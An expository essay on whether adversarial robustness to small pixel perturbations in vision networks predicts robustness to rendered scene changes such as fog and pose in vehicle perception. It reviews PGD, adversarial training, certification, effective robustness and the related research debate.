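# Whether robustness to small pixel changes predicts robustness to scene changes in vehicle perception

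## The two kinds of robustness, and what it means for one to predict the other

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use neural networks to work out from camera images where other vehicles are, which parts of the picture show drivable surface, and what signs mean. Robustness usually means how well such a network keeps working when its input differs from the training images. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) takes its general definition from the draft standard ISO/IEC 25059, which defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No test covers every circumstance, so researchers pick a family of changes and test against that. Two of these families, small pixel changes and scene changes, have very little in common.

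One kind of robustness test lets an attacker change every pixel value in a camera image of a parked car, each by at most 8 of the 255 grey levels. To a person, the image looks the same, or perhaps slightly grainy. Another kind of test turns the car by 20 degrees and adds fog. This changes the image almost everywhere, and by far more than 8 levels where pale road replaces dark bodywork, but a person can still see the car. The question is whether a network that passes the first test is more likely to find the car in the second.

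### Pixel-norm robustness

Write x for the image, F for the network, y for the correct output and δ for a change added to the pixels. The network has pixel-norm robustness at x, with budget ε, if

F(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so "at most 8 levels per pixel" is an l-infinity budget of 8/255 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. The l-2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. An l-2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel value, about 25 levels to each of 100, or about 8 levels to each of 1,000. The two budgets are not interchangeable. A standard image classifier has 150,528 input values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), and changing them all by 8 levels gives an l-2 distance of about 12.

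The property must hold for every allowed δ, which makes it hard to check. With an 8-level budget, each of the 150,528 input values has up to 17 possible settings, so there are too many combinations to try them all. One can either search for a δ that breaks the network or prove that none exists.

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It starts from a random point inside the budget and computes the gradient of the loss (the network's training error on this image) with respect to the pixels. Then it moves every pixel a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

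xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ),

where Π is the pulling back. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 levels each under a budget of 8. Work on driving often uses less. *RESBev* (2026), which concerns networks that build a bird's-eye map from a car's several cameras, runs PGD at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, with 5, 10 and 15 steps.

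Adversarial training puts the attack inside the learning loop. For each batch of training images, PGD finds damaging changes against the network as it currently stands, and the network then learns from the damaged images. Formally, training looks for weights w that minimise the average over the data of the largest loss within the budget:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ].

In 2017 this gave a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Those numbers are now out of date. The most robust of the 98 models compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 93.6% on untouched images and, at the same budget, 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

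A failed PGD attack does not prove robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed, and stronger attacks have broken many published defences. Certification uses proof instead of searching for a successful attack. Exact methods determine whether a damaging δ exists within the budget, while conservative methods either prove that none exists or are inconclusive. The certified radius is the distance around an input within which a proof holds.

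Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the cleanest formula for one. They replace the network's answer on x by a vote over many copies of x, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the leading class wins at least a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up at most p_B, the outcome of the vote cannot change within an l-2 radius of

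R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 the radius is about 1.16. Since one can only estimate the vote shares by sampling, the guarantee comes with a stated confidence (99.9%, say) and is not absolute.

Proving robustness outright still takes a lot of computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that current verification tools attempt under a time limit. Its vision transformers (the architecture behind many recent vision models) have two or three layers, classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and are tested with a perturbation limit of 1/255. Its traffic-sign networks have roughly one to two million parameters. The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138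 million parameters, and its problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

### Scene-change robustness

The turned car in fog calls for a different description, because the change happens in the world and only afterwards reaches the pixels. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, describe the scene by a vector θ of scene parameters: the pose and colour of each object, its texture, the camera position, the light, the weather. A renderer R turns the vector into an image, x = R(θ). Given a stated range Θ for the parameters, the network has scene-change robustness over Θ if

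F(R(θ)) = y(θ) for every θ in Θ.

This formula has the same form as the pixel one but differs in two ways. First, the correct answer depends on θ. When the car turns, its outline in the image changes, and so does the correct bounding box. The new box can be computed automatically because the renderer's settings specify where the car is. In the pixel definition, y stays the same because the changes are too small to alter what the picture shows.

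The other difference is that θ has no natural unit of size. There is no natural way to combine twenty degrees of rotation and a given density of fog into one distance. Jain and colleagues do use a norm on θ, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether one function can capture a suitable notion of distance, and that a good one would also have to follow human perception. The practical solution is to give each parameter its own limits, as *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (2019) does for 12 rendering factors, including the angle and energy of the sun, the position of a lamp and the viewpoint. For a car, the obvious source of limits is the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, light and speeds in which the system is designed to work.

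A semantic counterexample is a θ inside the range whose rendered image makes the network fail. One can search for it with the same methods used in pixel attacks. If the renderer is differentiable, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to scene parameters such as pose or sun angle, and PGD can follow that gradient to increase the loss. Using such a renderer, Jain and colleagues changed the positions, orientations and colours of cars in a synthetic street scene until a detector missed a grey car in the immediate foreground. Without gradients, one can still search by repeatedly changing θ, rendering the image and scoring the network's output.

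How often a network fails over Θ and how badly it can fail are separate quantities. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates the task of finding any failure at all from that of estimating the failure probability. Applied to scenes, the average failure rate is

P_fail = E[ 1{F(R(θ)) is wrong} ],

with θ drawn from some distribution, so the number depends on how common one takes fog to be. The worst case needs no distribution, only the range. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, write it as the supremum of the loss over all settings of the generator that makes their scenes.

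A network can do very well on average and still fail badly at the worst point. Suppose the failing combinations fill one millionth of the range. The average failure rate is then 0.0001%, and a test on 10,000 randomly drawn scenes has a 99% chance of finding none of them. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hamdi and Ghanem, 2019) reports a similar pattern. When the camera rotated slightly around a rendered teapot, the confidence of InceptionV3, a classifier of that period, fell from 100% to almost nothing. The paper also maps confidence over two viewing angles at once and shows pockets of failure inside regions of otherwise high confidence.

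Combinations of scene changes also matter. In the driving experiments of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), one of the most severe failures occurred when several extreme conditions coincided with a tree blocking the view. A test that varies one parameter at a time would not have covered that combination.

The worst case reflects the network's robustness only if every scene in the range can be labeled. If the range includes fog thick enough to hide the car completely, the worst case is an image that nobody could label. Nugent and Deng therefore build their generators so that every scene has a recoverable answer, ruling out, for instance, a chair with only its legs showing. They then search with up to 50 million rendered queries. The result is still a lower bound on the true worst case because the search can miss harder scenes, just as a failed PGD attack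 does not certify that a network is robust.

Pixel-norm robustness is defined by the worst case, while many scene tests report averages. A study that compares a PGD score with a mean score over rendered scenes therefore changes both the type of perturbation and the way failure is summarised. If the two scores disagree, it may be hard to tell which change is responsible.

### Scores for driving networks, and the corruptions in between

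"Correct output" is simple for a classifier. A driving network mostly detects objects or labels pixels, and there correctness comes in degrees.

Both of the usual scores rest on intersection over union, which is the area shared by the prediction and the truth divided by the total area they cover. For pixel labelling, mIoU is the mean of this ratio over classes such as road, car and pedestrian. For detection, a predicted box counts as a hit if its intersection over union with a true box exceeds a threshold. Lowering the confidence required to report a box lets the detector find more of the real cars but also produces more false detections. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over classes.

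Either score can replace accuracy in the definitions above if we specify how large a drop counts as a failure. But both scores aggregate results over a whole test set, so a model with a respectable mAP can still miss a safety-critical car.

The size of the attack also matters, because an attack that makes every model fail cannot be used to compare their robustness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, and almost all the segmentation models failed completely at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

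Much of the evidence on robustness comes from a third kind of test, separate from pixel attacks and rendered scenes, which uses ordinary photographs degraded by algorithm. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 types of degradation, called common corruptions, each at five severities. They include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes in brightness, contrast and compression. The paper's score is an average over corruptions, which it explicitly contrasts with the worst case over small changes tailored to one classifier.

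Common corruptions share features with both pixel attacks and scene changes. Like a pixel attack, a corruption alters a finished image, and the noise corruptions resemble a random δ but are much larger. Corruptions are also often named after something physical, and they don't depend on the network under test, as with scene changes. But a corruption may not reproduce the physical effect it is named after. The original fog corruption lays a random cloud pattern over the photograph without accounting for distance, whereas in real fog, or in a renderer that models it, a car 80 metres away fades far more than one at 10 metres. (A later set, the 3D common corruptions, adds depth to some effects, including fog.) No corruption of this sort can turn the parked car or show its far side.

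Driving research uses such tests heavily. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), for example, takes its weather evaluation from nuScenes-C, a driving benchmark with simulated fog, snow, sunlight, rain and night. So when a paper reports robustness to fog, it is worth checking whether the researchers varied the fog density in a scene or filtered a photograph. Terminology in standards does not help much. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 separates deliberate attacks from data corruption and lists geometric changes such as rotation under corruption.

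Researchers can also test robustness with a natural distribution shift, where the new test images are unmodified photographs taken under other conditions. These photographs have realism that rendered images may lack, but researchers can't adjust the sun angle in them or search for a worst case beyond the existing photographs.

### Three meanings of "predict"

People who say that pixel-norm robustness predicts scene-change robustness, or that it doesn't, may have any of three claims in mind.

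The strictest is about coverage: a pixel certificate logically covers a scene change. Suppose a proof guarantees the same output everywhere within ε of the image x, and the image of the changed scene, R(θ′), lies within ε of x. Then the proof applies to the changed scene and no further test is needed. Whether this ever happens is a question about how far a turn of the car or a bank of fog moves the pixels, and one can measure that without running a network at all. If R(θ′) lies outside the certified radius, the certificate gives no information about it; the network may still be right. For a detector there is a further catch. The certificate guarantees that the output stays the same, and once the car has turned far enough the same box is the wrong box. (One can also certify directly over a range of scene parameters, which is a different guarantee.)

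A second claim is that training a network to resist pixel attacks makes it fail less often under scene changes. A natural test of this causal claim is to train two copies of one architecture on the same data, one of them adversarially, and count the failures of both on the same rendered scenes. The claim could be true even if every scene change alters pixels by more than the pixel budget allows. For instance, adversarial training might make a network rely less on faint textures and more on shapes that remain visible in fog. It could also increase failures by using up capacity that the network needed for unusual poses.

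The third is the claim that, among the models being compared, those that score higher on pixel-norm robustness also score higher on scene-change robustness. Such a ranking might be enough for a carmaker choosing between suppliers. The claim requires only a correlation across models, not a proof or a causal explanation, so it is the easiest of the three to get wrong.

Most of these claims can be true when others are false. Rankings on the two tests could agree because larger networks do better on both, even if adversarial training by itself does not improve robustness to scene changes. Or adversarial training could make every network slightly more robust to scene changes without changing which supplier's network ranks first. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for another, and "robustness transfers" is too vague to count as a finding unless the specific claim is stated.

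### Ordinary accuracy as a confounder

Ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified test images like those in training, makes the ranking claim easy to misread. A network that recognises more cars in clear weather will usually recognise more of them in fog too, because it is better at recognising cars in general. If ordinary accuracy also rises with pixel-norm robustness in some collection of models, the two robustness scores will correlate even with no direct link between them.

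*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), a study of 204 ImageNet models, gives an example with two models. The first model's accuracy falls from 0.80 on the standard test set to 0.75 on the shifted one, and the second's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is one point more accurate under the shift, but most people would call the first more robust because it lost only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second.

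Their remedy is to ask how well a model does under the shift compared with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Take models with no special robustness training, plot acc₂ against acc₁ and fit a curve β through them (in practice a straight line, after rescaling both axes). The effective robustness of a model is its height above that curve:

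ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Suppose for illustration that the curve gives β(0.80) = 0.66 and β(0.90) = 0.80. The model that went from 0.80 to 0.75 then has ρ = +0.09, and the one that went from 0.90 to 0.76 has ρ = −0.04. The first model therefore ranks higher by ρ, even though its final score is lower.

Effective robustness has a loophole, however. A training method could lower a model's ordinary accuracy a great deal and its shifted accuracy somewhat less, and ρ would go up although the model had become worse at everything. So there is a companion measure, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that received the robustness treatment with the model f that it came from:

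τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A useful treatment should make both ρ and τ positive.

The loophole is a real concern with adversarial training, because the method lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones. The 30 ImageNet models, trained to withstand l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, averaged 73.1% ordinary accuracy, 8.5 points below the same architectures without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, the average gap to a matched or closely related architecture was 17.5 points.

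This example uses rounded ImageNet figures for the standard test and, again, invented numbers for the shifted one. A normal model scores 0.82 on the standard test and 0.69 on the shifted test, exactly on the curve. Its adversarially trained version scores 0.73 and 0.64, where the curve would predict a shifted score of 0.58. Then ρ = 0.64 − 0.58 = +0.06 and τ = 0.64 − 0.69 = −0.05. From the same pair of models, one paper could truthfully report that adversarial training improved robustness to the shift, and another that it made shifted accuracy worse. For a car on a foggy road, τ seems closer to what matters, because the car depends on the model's accuracy in fog, whatever its accuracy in clear weather. But ρ is the better guide to whether pixel robustness adds information beyond ordinary accuracy.

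Ordinary accuracy alone does not determine robustness to scene changes either. Hamdi and Ghanem found that InceptionV3 was more accurate than ResNet50, another classifier of the time, but less robust to changes of viewpoint. That is only one pair of old models on rendered objects, but it shows that the curve β describes a tendency with exceptions on either side.

Applying this to vehicle perception requires replacing accuracy with mAP or mIoU and refitting β to driving models for the particular scene change. Taori and colleagues warn that other shifts may follow other trends, and that the baseline may depend on more than ordinary accuracy, such as architecture. With only a handful of detectors to fit, the curve will be uncertain, and so will every ρ calculated from it. A fair test of the ranking claim would still compare pixel-norm robustness with ρ rather than with the raw score in fog,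 because the raw score mostly reflects how good each network was to begin with.

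## The case for pixel-norm robustness as a stand-in

In *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that robustness to small pixel changes, measured by an ℓₚ norm such as l-2 or l-infinity, is a minimal requirement for using a network where security matters. They call it the "bedrock" for wider kinds of robustness. Defenders of pixel-norm robustness know that fog is not a small pixel change, and Mangal and colleagues grant that the rotated views of an object do not fit inside a ball of small pixel changes either.

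Pixel-norm tests are appealing partly because they are easy to reproduce. A budget of 8/255 means the same thing in every laboratory, and anyone with the network and the test photographs can rerun the test. A scene test also needs a renderer, 3D models of cars and roads, and an agreed range for each parameter. Two teams that choose these differently will get different scores.

A pixel norm also makes it possible to prove robustness, which Mangal and colleagues see as the way to end the cycle of attackers and defenders outdoing each other. Their measure is verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a certifier proves that no change within ε alters the output. Unlike a PGD score, this share is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker limited to ε, which they prove assuming that images with different labels lie at least 2ε apart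 and that the true label stays constant within ε.

Defenders of pixel-norm tests argue that nobody could write down an equivalent guarantee for "looks the same to a person". One could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might then fool both networks at once. This seems right about similarity in general, but a driving test doesn't need a general notion. With the renderer and the limits fixed, a range of sun angles is as exact as a pixel budget. It is still unclear whether the rendered fog resembles real fog, and the pixel test avoids that question only because it doesn't include fog.

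"Bedrock" also combines two claims. The first is that researchers can reuse the methods they built for pixels on other kinds of change, for example by describing a rotation by its angle and putting a bound on that angle. That is a good reason to study pixel norms, but a carmaker learns nothing from it about a particular network. Using pixel robustness as a stand-in depends on the second claim, that a network with better pixel robustness is also more robust to other kinds of change. Mangal and colleagues support this claim in one sentence, with two citations. The fuller arguments for it concern what a network has learned, how it responds to random noise, and which features of an image it uses.

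### Invisible changes and what the network has learned

Mangal and colleagues illustrate the first of these arguments with a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls often appear with dogs in the training photographs, so the shortcut usually works, but no person would accept it as a reason. Mangal and colleagues call a network "conceptually sound" if it relies on features that people recognise as appropriate. An adversarial change means nothing to a person, so a network whose output it can change must be relying on unsound features. In a car detector, those features might also change when the paint or the light does.

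The argument's last step, that the failures found by pixel attacks also occur in real scenes, is doubtful. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors fell near the true boundary between the classes, on images that are also harder for people. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, but they fell by 90% when the attacker could use only images that the task itself could produce. If road scenes behave the same way, most of the failures that a pixel attack finds are on images that no camera on a road would record. The 90% figure probably doesn't transfer, because this was one artificial task and a real training set covers road scenes much less densely, but the result still weakens the argument.

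In their sympathetic review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report that the internal representations of robust networks seem closer to human intuition, but they treat this as a hypothesis that still needs confirming.

Mangal and colleagues also cite work on vision-based control systems, in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the images where they were locally robust. Local robustness could therefore help indicate when a car's detector is reliable. But this correlation is across images within one network, so it doesn't show that a more robust network performs better when the scene changes.

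### From adversarial distance to random noise

The argument from random noise is the most precise of the three, and for a linear classifier it is exact. Such a classifier computes w·x + b and answers according to the sign. The l-2 distance from the image x to the boundary is

r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

and since an attacker does best by heading straight for the boundary, r is also the size of the smallest successful attack. Now add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that lies along w can carry the image across the boundary. Along any fixed direction, that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. So

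P(error) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 the error rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Doubling r to 1 gives Φ(−4), about 0.003%. Twice the adversarial distance cuts the errors in noise by a factor of about 700.

The formula also works backwards. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Its nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(0.01), or about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical draw of this noise has length 5.5. The image survives 99% of random changes of that length, and yet a fatal change lies more than 20 times closer. (With two classes, the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues is this same expression.)

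Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the rule also holds approximately for the curved boundaries of deep networks when the curvature is small. For an image with d pixel values, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter the output. For a standard ImageNet picture, √d is almost 400. If an attacker can pick the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor becomes √(d/m). Fawzi and colleagues tested this on three networks (LeNet, VGG-F and VGG-19), with subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones.

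Ford and colleagues tested the link to noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, and they used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased both σ and the distance to the nearest error, but it increased the distance more. Testing with noise also helped identify ineffective defences, since several published methods that had only hidden the gradient from attackers, without making the network more robust, did not improve tolerance of noise either.

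One version of the link holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies fail, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So if that distance is large, the error rate in noise must be low. But a pixel test measures distances around clean images, and a network can do well on that test without improving in noise. Ford and colleagues found this in the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues released for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

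### Fog has a direction

So the noise argument holds up reasonably well, for noise. It depends on the noise having no preferred direction, and a scene change does have one. If fog turns the image x into x + v, a linear classifier goes wrong when the part of v that points at the boundary exceeds r:

c · ‖v‖ > r,

where c is the cosine of the angle between v and the shortest path to the boundary. For a random direction in a standard ImageNet picture, c is typically around 1/√d, or 0.0026.

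An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on c. Suppose the fog shifts pixel values by 33 levels (root mean square), which makes ‖v‖ about 50. If v pointed in a random direction, its component toward the boundary would be only 0.13, and a classifier with r = 0.5 would keep its prediction. If c were 0.05 instead, v would still be almost perpendicular to the direction of the boundary, at 87 degrees, but the component would be 2.5. The prediction would then change even if r were doubled to 1.

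For the same reason, the subspace result can't be applied to scene changes, since it assumes a random subspace. A scene with 12 parameters moves the image, to a first approximation, within a 12-dimensional subspace. If that subspace were random, the network would tolerate scene changes √(150,528/12) = 112 times larger than its adversarial distance. But it isn't random, because when a car turns, its image moves along some of the directions that a car detector has to use.

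Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, worked out what happens in between, for Gaussian noise whose pixel values vary together according to a covariance matrix Σ. With the total variance fixed at 1, the ratio of tolerable noise to adversarial distance is of the order of

‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖.

For independent noise, the ratio equals √d. It falls as the noise concentrates in the directions the classifier uses, and reaches 1 when all the noise lies along w.

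Franceschi and colleagues also tested structured noise on VGG-19, adding it only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs. The ratio mostly stayed between half and twice √d, as their theory predicted for typical directions. It was sometimes higher on photographs with many white pixels, meaning the network was more robust to this noise than predicted. They suspect this is because white pixels often belong to the background. Fog washes out the outline of the car as well as the background, so the network could easily be less robust to fog than the theory predicts.

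### Shape instead of texture

The other technical argument for the stand-in view concerns structured changes. Ordinary image classifiers rely heavily on texture, such as fur or the grain of a surface. If adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape, it should help the network recognize a car that has an unusual paint finish or whose fine detail is hidden by rain.

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested whether adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. They compared ordinary versions of three architectures with adversarially trained versions (an l-2 budget of 3, with 7 PGD steps), using pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the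 answer matched the shape about 25% of the time for the ordinary networks and about 67% for the adversarially trained ones. The increase appeared in all three architectures.

To test whether the shift helps, Chen and colleagues altered photographs that both the standard and adversarially trained versions of a network had classified correctly, which removes much of the difference in ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 4% to 22% on plain silhouettes and from 17% to 54% on pure black-and-white versions. This supports the view, since turning a photograph into a silhouette changes it far more than the pixel budget allows.

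The gain did not extend to common corruptions in general. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of the ImageNet test set, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 57% to 49% for ResNet-50 and from 58% to 39% for GoogLeNet, but raised it from 35% to 45% for AlexNet, the oldest of the three. Chen and colleagues also found that adversarial training had turned many individual units into detectors of simple things like colours and smooth patterns, so the networks' final answers could depend more on shape without a better internal model of a car.

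Methods other than adversarial training can also shift a network's preference from texture towards shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training with colour distortion, noise and blur reduces texture bias substantially. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes training on images with conflicting shape and texture so that the network uses both cues, which improved both accuracy and robustness to common corruptions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that ordinary networks have a texture bias at all. A supplier that wants a detector that relies on shape can measure that reliance directly instead of inferring it from a pixel-robustness score.

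### What adversarial training gives up in fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation, based on spatial frequency, for why a network that ignores fine texture would do worse on some corruptions. One can write any image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, like the change from bright sky to dark road, and high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next, like gravel or sensor noise. Random noise adds high-frequency content and blur removes it, while fog and loss of contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies, which makes it less sensitive to damage to fine detail but more sensitive to damage to the slow variations.

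Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions, averaged over five severities, mostly fit this account. The last column gives results for an ordinary network with a filter in front that removes high frequencies.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
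| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Contrast loss | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

In relative robustness (τ), adversarial training gained 23 points on glass blur and lost 17 on fog. The fog loss is about twice the loss on untouched images, so lower ordinary accuracy alone doesn't explain it. The result for contrast is less clear. The average loss is smaller than the loss on untouched images, but at the most severe setting Ford and colleagues measured 85.7% accuracy for an ordinary network and 55.3% for an adversarially trained one.

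The bottom row shows none of this. Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose by almost 4 points, so someone could fairly report that pixel robustness had transferred. But the mean corruption error, a standard score that divides each error rate by the ordinary network's error rate on the same corruption, worsened from 100 to 108. The error rate in fog rose from 10% to 27%, and that ratio of 2.7 raises the mean considerably.

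Yin and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by adding noise of a fixed l-2 size confined to one frequency band. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one in the lowest band, but more in the high band. The low-pass filter result supports the same explanation, since discarding fine detail, with no attacks in training, reproduced the gains on noise and blur and the losses on fog and contrast.

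Frequency is only part of the explanation, however. Yin and colleagues made a "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on it. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, when it should have improved if only frequency mattered. Fog, whether real or synthetic, has structure that random noise with the same spectrum lacks. The pattern may also differ between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that which frequencies a model is sensitive to depends on its dataset, training method and architecture. A detector trained on road scenes could therefore be weak at different frequencies.

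*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) gives a more general account. It shows that networks tend to ignore features that don't help to separate the classes, and that adversarial training exploits this tendency. Ignoring a feature is useful if the scene change affects that feature, but the network then depends more on the remaining features, which fog can remove.

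### The reply: use a smaller budget

Defenders of adversarial training have a good answer to some of this criticism. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies used publicly available robust networks, usually trained at a budget of 8/255, without tuning the budget for corruptions. When they did tune it, a small network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images scored 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at 8/255. The best l-2 version reached 83.4% and improved average accuracy in each of the four corruption groups (noise, blur, weather and digital). Its accuracy on uncorrupted images fell by only 1.5 points.

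Their explanation is that training on random noise teaches the network about changes of roughly one size, whereas training on the worst case within a ball constrains everything inside it. Networks trained on noise alone did best near the noise level they had trained on and worse below it. The remedy was simple, though. Mixing clean and noisy images half and half raised accuracy on the corruptions to 85.0%, slightly above the adversarially trained networks. (The comparison flatters noise training a little, because noise is among the corruptions in the test.)

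The benefit almost disappeared on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best budget improved accuracy under corruption from 47.5% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under fog and contrast corruptions still fell with every method that Kireev and colleagues compared, including tuned adversarial training.

*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which trained networks across a range of budgets, also found that accuracy fell on almost all corruptions once the budget passed 1 or 2. Adversarial training with a small budget can therefore help, but a larger budget makes a network more robust to pixel attacks and less robust to corruptions. A buyer who used pixel robustness as a stand-in and picked the network with the best score at 8/255 could easily end up with one that handles corruptions worse.

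That conclusion may be out of date for CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at large budgets to lost ordinary accuracy, but the best network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison resists attacks at 8/255 and has about the same ordinary accuracy as the networks they trained with a small budget. On ImageNet, this robustness still comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy, and road images are closer in size and detail to ImageNet photographs than to CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images.

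## The case for measuring scene changes directly

Almost every change in a car's camera images comes from a change in the scene, such as another car turning, the sun sinking or fog coming in. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) therefore want researchers to prioritise changes that could arise naturally where the network will work, though they still think arbitrary pixel changes are worth studying for security. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) are more critical of pixel tests in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, arguing that they have limited practical value because no physical process produces the changes, and that the resulting defences only work against unrealistic images.

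*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) argues that because a pixel attack sets each pixel separately, there is an infinitesimal chance that any real combination of camera, light, traffic and weather would produce the same pattern. This argument applies to accidents but not to deliberate attacks. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that attackers don't need invisible changes, because nobody checks every image that an automated system receives. An attacker could put a visible sticker on a traffic sign instead.

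A failure stated in scene parameters is also more useful to engineers. If a detector misses a car at a given angle with the sun at a given height, another team can render the scene again and check whether those conditions fall inside the operational design domain. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* identified fog density and sun altitude as strong influences on detection in a first round of experiments, then used such findings to design harder scenes for a second. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) tested a driving network in the simulator CARLA while varying the weather and the height and pitch of the camera. The network was very sensitive to slight changes in the camera's position, while weather mattered least. A carmaker that wanted to reuse the network in a taller vehicle would know to fix its sensitivity to camera position.

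Scene parameters also help to show which failures are dangerous. The main example in Dreossi and colleagues' paper is an emergency braking system that must keep the car at least 2 metres from an obstacle. They first simulate the system with an image classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. They search for errors only in situations that are safe in the first simulation and unsafe in the second, because those are the ones where the classifier's answer matters. By varying the other car's position and the image brightness, they find one misclassified car that was too far away to be a hazard and another that was close and slightly on the wrong side of the road. A pixel-norm score counts these two errors equally, but a scene test can distinguish them because θ includes the distance to the other car.

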